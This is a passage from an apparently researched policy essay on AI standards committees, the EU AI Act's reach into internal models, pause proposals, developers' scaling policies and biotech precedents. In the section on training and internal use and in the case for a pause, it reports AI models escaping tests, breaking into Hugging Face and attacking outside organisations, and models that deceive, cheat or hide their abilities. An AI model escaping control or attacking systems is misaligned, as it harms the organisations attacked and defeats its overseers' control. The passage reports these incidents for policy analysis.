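Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO, IEC and similar bodies should not try to standardise the newest parts of AI. They distinguish "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, from "leading-edge" ones, such as how to test a new model for a new danger. Under their proposal, standards bodies would write general rules about management and process, while government AI safety institutes and industry groups such as the benchmark developer MLCommons would write detailed specifications and revise them as models change.

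A standard might require a company to test each model for dangerous capabilities before release. An AI safety institute would specify the tests and could replace one within weeks if models learned to pass it without being safe.

The interviews suggest several reasons for this division besides the official timetables. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process. Opening committees to more people has also slowed their work, because irregular attendees sometimes reopen nearly settled questions. Fast-track procedures save time, but they allow less scrutiny and are still slow compared with AI development.

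This division of labour would also make slow consensus less useful for slowing development. If the general standard were already in force, a company would need only the current tests, which a faster organisation would supply. However, Roberts and Ziosi note that the faster organisations work more closely with the advanced AI companies, which gives those companies an opportunity to influence the tests they will have to take.

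The study is better evidence about how standards committees work than about who attends them. The interviewees were a deliberately varied group, and some had an interest in promoting their own institutions. There is little public data on participation, so the finding that OpenAI and some other developers are largely absent rests on what the interviewees observed. Absent developers may also prefer to influence AI rules elsewhere, for example through the code of practice.

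### Training and internal use

Even a strict rule about placing models on the market might leave much of frontier development unrestricted, because product law usually applies when a company offers something to others. A carmaker may build and crash a prototype that it could never sell, and the AI Act likewise exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service.

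The exempt stage is unusually important for AI because a company can use a model before releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that companies' best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. Companies already use unreleased models to help develop the next generation, and a ban on sales alone would not stop that work.

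Pistillo argues that the Act may nevertheless reach some internal use:

1. A developer builds its model into an internal system, such as a coding agent with access to the company's servers.
2. Staff in the EU start using the system, which arguably means that the company has put it into service.
3. The Act's preamble treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system that is in service.
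4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has seen the model.

The same preamble, however, excludes a model used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The company could argue that its coding agent is convenient but not essential. Regulators could reply that the company depends on the agent to build the products it sells.

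A second exemption covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, to exclude research aimed at improving a commercial product, but concedes that the boundary is unclear. A study of how neural networks represent ideas may look like pure science, but the company could later use the results to train its next model.

Pistillo's arguments also depend on a link to the EU, such as European staff who use the system or its output. The case for applying EU law would be much weaker if a developer kept an internal model and everything it produced in California.

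These questions became urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had attacked three outside organisations during testing, and Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Lawyers questioned whether the Act applied, given its exemption for research and testing.

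In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It also acknowledges that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May, which implies that some duties already apply during testing. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the Commission has the powers it needs. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how those powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation.

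The Commission's position seems strongest for a model that later goes on sale, because the legal duties can then cover its whole development. It is weaker for a model the company never releases, because that model may never come under the law. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

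A ruling for the Commission would require companies to manage risks earlier, but it would not make them wait for a standard before training. California avoids part of the dispute by regulating the developer directly. Its law expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, but they can keep using those models while they do so.

### Models released while the committee worked

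Developers released several generations of models in the 41 months between the Commission's request for the high-risk standards and its citation of the first one. The table compares some of those releases with the progress of the standards. Its last column gives METR's estimate of the longest software task each model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

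| Date | Progress of the standards | Model released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | The Commission requests them in May | GPT-4, in March | About 5 minutes |
| June–July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act in July | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June | Just under 20 minutes |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes | OpenAI's o3 | About 1.5 hours |
| August 2025 | The second deadline passes | GPT-5 | About 2.3 hours |
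| November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4.8 hours |
| February 2026 | Drafting continues | Claude Opus 4.6 | More than 10 hours |

The last estimate is very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long and had changed its set of tasks since the earlier estimates. The first standard arrived eight months after the last release in the table, so the comparison leaves out progress made in those months. METR found that the length of tasks that AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the 41 months would cover nearly six doublings.

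Frontier development continued without the missing standards, but the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the law had required developers to wait for them before releasing models. The standards concern high-risk uses, and developers didn't need them to release a general-purpose model. The dates also don't rule out a smaller effect, since legal uncertainty might have slowed some companies while the industry as a whole kept advancing. METR's measure covers ability at software tasks rather than safety, so it doesn't show whether earlier standards would have prevented any harm.

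In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the industry needed a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. This also suggests that the missing standards were not slowing development much, since the three executives would have had less reason to call for a slowdown if the missing standards had already been causing one.

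## Whether frontier development could be made to wait for a standard

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for a slowdown milder than a pause. Companies would keep training models but take longer over each one, so that they have time to make it safe and outside evaluators have time to check it. Others want development to stop until adequate safety rules exist. If a law required this, a slow committee could hold back frontier AI much as slow talks have held back seabed mining.

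### Two public appeals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though they could keep refining existing systems. According to Fortune (2023), the letter called for companies and academics to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused to pause.

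More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but it did not secure one. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom". When the six months ended, Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed instead to hearings in Congress and a stronger draft of the EU's AI law.

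Six months would have been very little time to write the protocols. ISO and IEC need about that long for their formal comment and voting periods, not counting drafting. Even if every developer had complied, the pause could have ended before the protocols meant to justify ending it were finished.

The institute's next appeal, in October 2025, had no time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories included Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely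 and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it.

The statement leaves open who would judge whether either condition was met. An ISO committee's chair can rule that an objection is not sustained opposition, but no one has that authority over science as a whole. A few prominent dissenters might keep the ban in place for decades, or a government might declare a consensus that didn't exist. Public support is easier to measure. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling by the organisers in which 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent preferred the status quo.

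### Bills that would require permission

A licensing system prohibits development unless the developer has a license. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested one to a Senate committee in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for one that September. Congress did not adopt either proposal.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a stricter proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

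Developers would then need permission at two points. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. So the bill would first stop all advanced development while the agency wrote its rules, then hold back each model until the agency had reviewed it. Only the first wait resembles a moratorium. The bill's summary gives no deadline for the rules, and an agency that was short of staff or hostile to AI could prolong the pause by not finishing them.

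The ban's scope is also uncertain. Casar said it would cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Amodei writes that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception but that the situation today is totally different. The ban might therefore cover models that companies already sell, depending on how the agency defined these characteristics.

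In March 2026, Sen. Bernie Sanders had earlier tried to restrict the computers instead. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presented a halt on AI data centres as a pause in AI development. The halt would cover building and upgrading data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law, according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Companies could still train models in the data centres they already had, so the halt would slow development rather than stop it.

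A bipartisan alternative, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have NIST publish standards for using AI agents safely. The standards would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams, so developers would not have to wait for them.

A mandatory pause would be hard to pass soon. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump, who can veto bills, has denounced what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, said in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that it is uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide federal pause.

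The government has already shown that it can take particular models off the market without a standard. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline that day, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026). The company said the order did not specify the security concerns. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

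A government that can stop a model in an afternoon doesn't need a slow standards committee to do it. A standard would be more useful for specifying what the developer must do to start again.

### Developers' promises to stop

Some developers have voluntarily promised to pause development if their safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the promise and reports that Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call that revision the policy's most significant update yet.

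Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, explains the change. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore lists the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

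Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what the policy calls a "highly capable" model. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, which is equivalent to 9 times as much computing (3 × 3). At double that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

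| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions match theirs |

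Neither promise applies if two companies are equally advanced and one is careless, although this may be when a pause is most needed. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision to its judgement. The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold has been difficult to apply.

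People disagree about whether the original policy was a binding promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that the policy had always allowed for changes if competitors did not make similar commitments, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

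OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes OpenAI as saying it would "halt further development" and Meta as saying it would "stop development" if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework also allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. A promise with such an exception may not hold under the competitive pressure it was meant to counter.

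Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies or auditors might do this voluntarily in the meantime. A standards body in this role would judge individual safety cases, which is closer to the FDA's work than to ISO's.

### Gene splicing: a pause that scientists ended themselves

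Biologists have deferred some of their own experiments while rules were being written. These pauses applied to research rather than products, so they help show whether a pause can cover the stage of development that product law tends to miss.

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Virus research, 2014–17 | Virus research, from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was allowed meanwhile? | All but two kinds of experiment | Work without new federal money, and exempted projects | Work without federal money |
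| Was the document late? | It had no deadline and took almost two years | It had no fixed deadline and took over three years | Yes, it missed a 120-day deadline |
| Was the research late? | Yes, most deferred work by at least seven months | Yes, for projects without an exemption | Probably, for projects that lost funding |
| Who could go ahead anyway? | Anyone willing to ignore colleagues | Anyone with other funding | Anyone with other funding |
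| How did the wait end? | Scientists agreed on precautions, which became US guidelines | The government adopted a review framework | It was to end with a new policy |

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiment until scientists understood the hazards better or had found ways to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would give bacteria genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

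Nobody could enforce this request, but researchers appear to have followed it. Their academic field was small, most of the Americans in it depended on funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and none had a gene-spliced product on sale. Frontier AI companies already sell products and don't depend on research grants.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the recombinant DNA work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The deferral mostly ended 16 months before those guidelines were ready, because agreement on the precautions mattered more to scientists than the final text.

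The NIH guidelines were compulsory only for institutions that took NIH money. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in Britain. Genentech, a new private company, used a synthetic gene, which the restrictions on human DNA did not cover, and was the first to make human insulin in bacteria. By then the NIH was starting to relax the rules because the feared accidents had not happened.

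The scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided when it was safe to resume them. Senator Edward Kennedy objected in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause.

### Virus research: a pause on public money

In 2011, two laboratories alarmed people by making a bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in January 2012, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. In 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals through the air. It also asked researchers to suspend existing experiments.

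The government's control over grants made this pause much easier to enforce than Berg's. The NIH said the pause had affected 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. But a scientist with private or foreign money could carry on, because the experiments were still legal.

Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, 38 months after it began, because the Department of Health and Human Services had adopted a framework for reviewing risky proposals and deciding which to fund. A federal advisory board had spent much of that time studying the risks and benefits, but scientists still disagreed about whether the experiments were worth the danger.

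The new procedure did not settle who should be trusted to judge. The department approved two bird flu projects without announcing it, and the public learned of the approvals from *Science* in February 2019. In 2023, Congress's audit office found that the framework did not specify clearly enough which proposals needed review.

President Trump ordered another pause in May 2025, covering federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a broader category than in 2014. The pause was to last at least until the White House science office replaced the existing policy. The office had 120 days to do so, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. The order did not provide for funding to resume if the policy was late, so the delay prolonged the pause.

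### Testing the designs

| Design | Is the default a ban? | Does it reach training? | Can developers move elsewhere? | Does a deadline lift it? | Who decides that the standard is good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | No, it was a request | Yes, above GPT-4's level | They could simply ignore it | Possibly, after six months or more | Unnamed outside experts |
| 2025 statement | Yes, for superintelligence | Yes | Yes, unless every capable country joins | No | Nobody in particular |
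| Sanders and Casar's bill | Yes, for advanced AI | Yes | Yes, outside the United States | No | A new federal agency |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | No | Yes, in two situations | Competitors can carry on | No, but losing its lead can end a delay | Anthropic |

Only the statement and the bill would make development wait for a standard, and neither is law. Both would also cover training, which a ban on sales alone would not.

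Enforcing a ban on training requires detecting the training. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, proposed a treaty that would require monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. But Prime Intellect had already trained a medium-sized model that year using scattered computers connected over the internet. That model was well behind the frontier, so the example shows that some training might escape monitoring, but not that a leading developer could evade a ban this way.

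Frontier development can move abroad more easily than it can be hidden. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that inspectors cannot examine a model the way they can examine a centrifuge. It adds that China put more money into its own chips when the United States restricted sales of advanced ones. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro called for a mechanism to let governments and leading developers pause together. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex process of arms control.

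AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that Amodei put the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low", though he thought it worth trying. His alternative is for democracies to slow down while restricting China's access to chips and protecting their own laboratories from theft. They would already need a large enough lead over China to do this.

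If a pause ends on a fixed date whether or not the standard exists, developers who dislike the draft can stall until then. If the pause has no end date, people who oppose AI gain from every month without agreement. A government could avoid both problems by setting a deadline and publishing its own interim standard if the committee missed it, much as the EU can fall back on common specifications. Both sides would know when the pause would end but not whether they would like the government's terms, so both would have a reason to settle.

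Developers might also be comfortable during a pause. In Levin's waiting game, firms take longer to agree when they earn money in the meantime. A pause on new training would let established companies keep selling their existing models, and no newcomer could overtake them. They would still have to pay for expensive data centres and satisfy investors who expected growth, so they probably wouldn't want the pause to last forever. But they could afford to hold out until the terms for ending it suited them.

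### The case for making developers wait

The main argument for a pause is that safety research needs time. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world and showed little dangerous behaviour to study. He compares doing safety research then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can investigate why. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on safety research.

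Judging by the agents that broke into Hugging Face, he also worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By comparison, ISO allows a committee three years to bring a standard to its final vote.

Some of this is speculative. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving AI systems will lead to an all-powerful one. Research on current models may not apply to much more capable ones, as Amodei's own comparison with bacteria suggests. If chips keep improving during a pause, developers might make up part of the lost progress as soon as it ends.

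A standard would improve on a simple pause by setting the conditions for resuming work. At Asilomar, biologists assigned precautions to each kind of experiment and let the less risky ones start first, without having to decide whether all gene splicing was safe. An AI standard could similarly let a developer train a larger model once the developer had shown, for example, that it could detect when the model was hiding its abilities. Companies would then have a commercial reason to fund research on detecting this.

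But biologists already knew how to seal a laboratory and weaken bacteria. Nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe. A standard that AI developers could meet now might therefore prove very little, and a demanding one might be impossible to meet for many years. People who think the danger is extreme would accept that delay, but anyone who expects AI to cure diseases soon, as Amodei does, would be giving up a great deal by waiting.

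### Objections to delay by committee

Setting up a standards process in the hope that it never finishes would be dishonest. Committee members would be pretending to negotiate, and the public would have no chance to vote on the real policy. The delay would also be hard to sustain, because ISO and IEC cancel or downgrade deadlocked projects, and lawmakers may postpone a legal duty instead of holding back the product.

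An unfinished standard also slows careful companies most, because they may hold back a model until they know what good practice is, while careless ones release theirs straight away. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause alone. Legislators can address this with rules that bind every developer, and Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside each company would make compliance easier to check. He adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A private agreement between competitors to delay better products could look like a cartel.

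Even if a moratorium bound every developer, the largest companies could still write the terms for ending it. They know the most about frontier models, and they might set requirements that their own models already met and that a newcomer could not afford. Newsweek reported that Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, replied to Amodei on X by accusing technology executives of writing the laws that regulate them. *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules. That division of authority is reasonable, but officials would still rely on the companies for much of the evidence.

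Deliberately slowing standard-setting would also delay standards that people need now. A hospital choosing software wants to know how thoroughly the supplier should have tested it, and a facial recognition company may need a standard before it can certify its product. If campaigners stall the committees to hold back the next frontier model, the hospital and the company lose guidance while frontier developers continue with models that no standard covers.

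An openly declared pause avoids several of these problems. Legislators would have to say what they were stopping and for how long, courts could review the decision, and voters could remove the people responsible. The standards committee could work as fast as possible, because the pause would not depend on its being slow. Foreign competition and the difficulty of proving that a model is safe would remain problems, but people could at least argue about them in public.

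The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, once made some gene-splicing research wait for safety rules. In July 1976, two weeks after the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council declared a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments because it was still worried about Harvard's planned laboratory. It appointed a panel of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to hear from scientists on both sides, and extended the moratorium once while the panel worked. In early 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research with stricter precautions than the NIH required, and the council made those precautions law in February. The pause lasted seven months, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.
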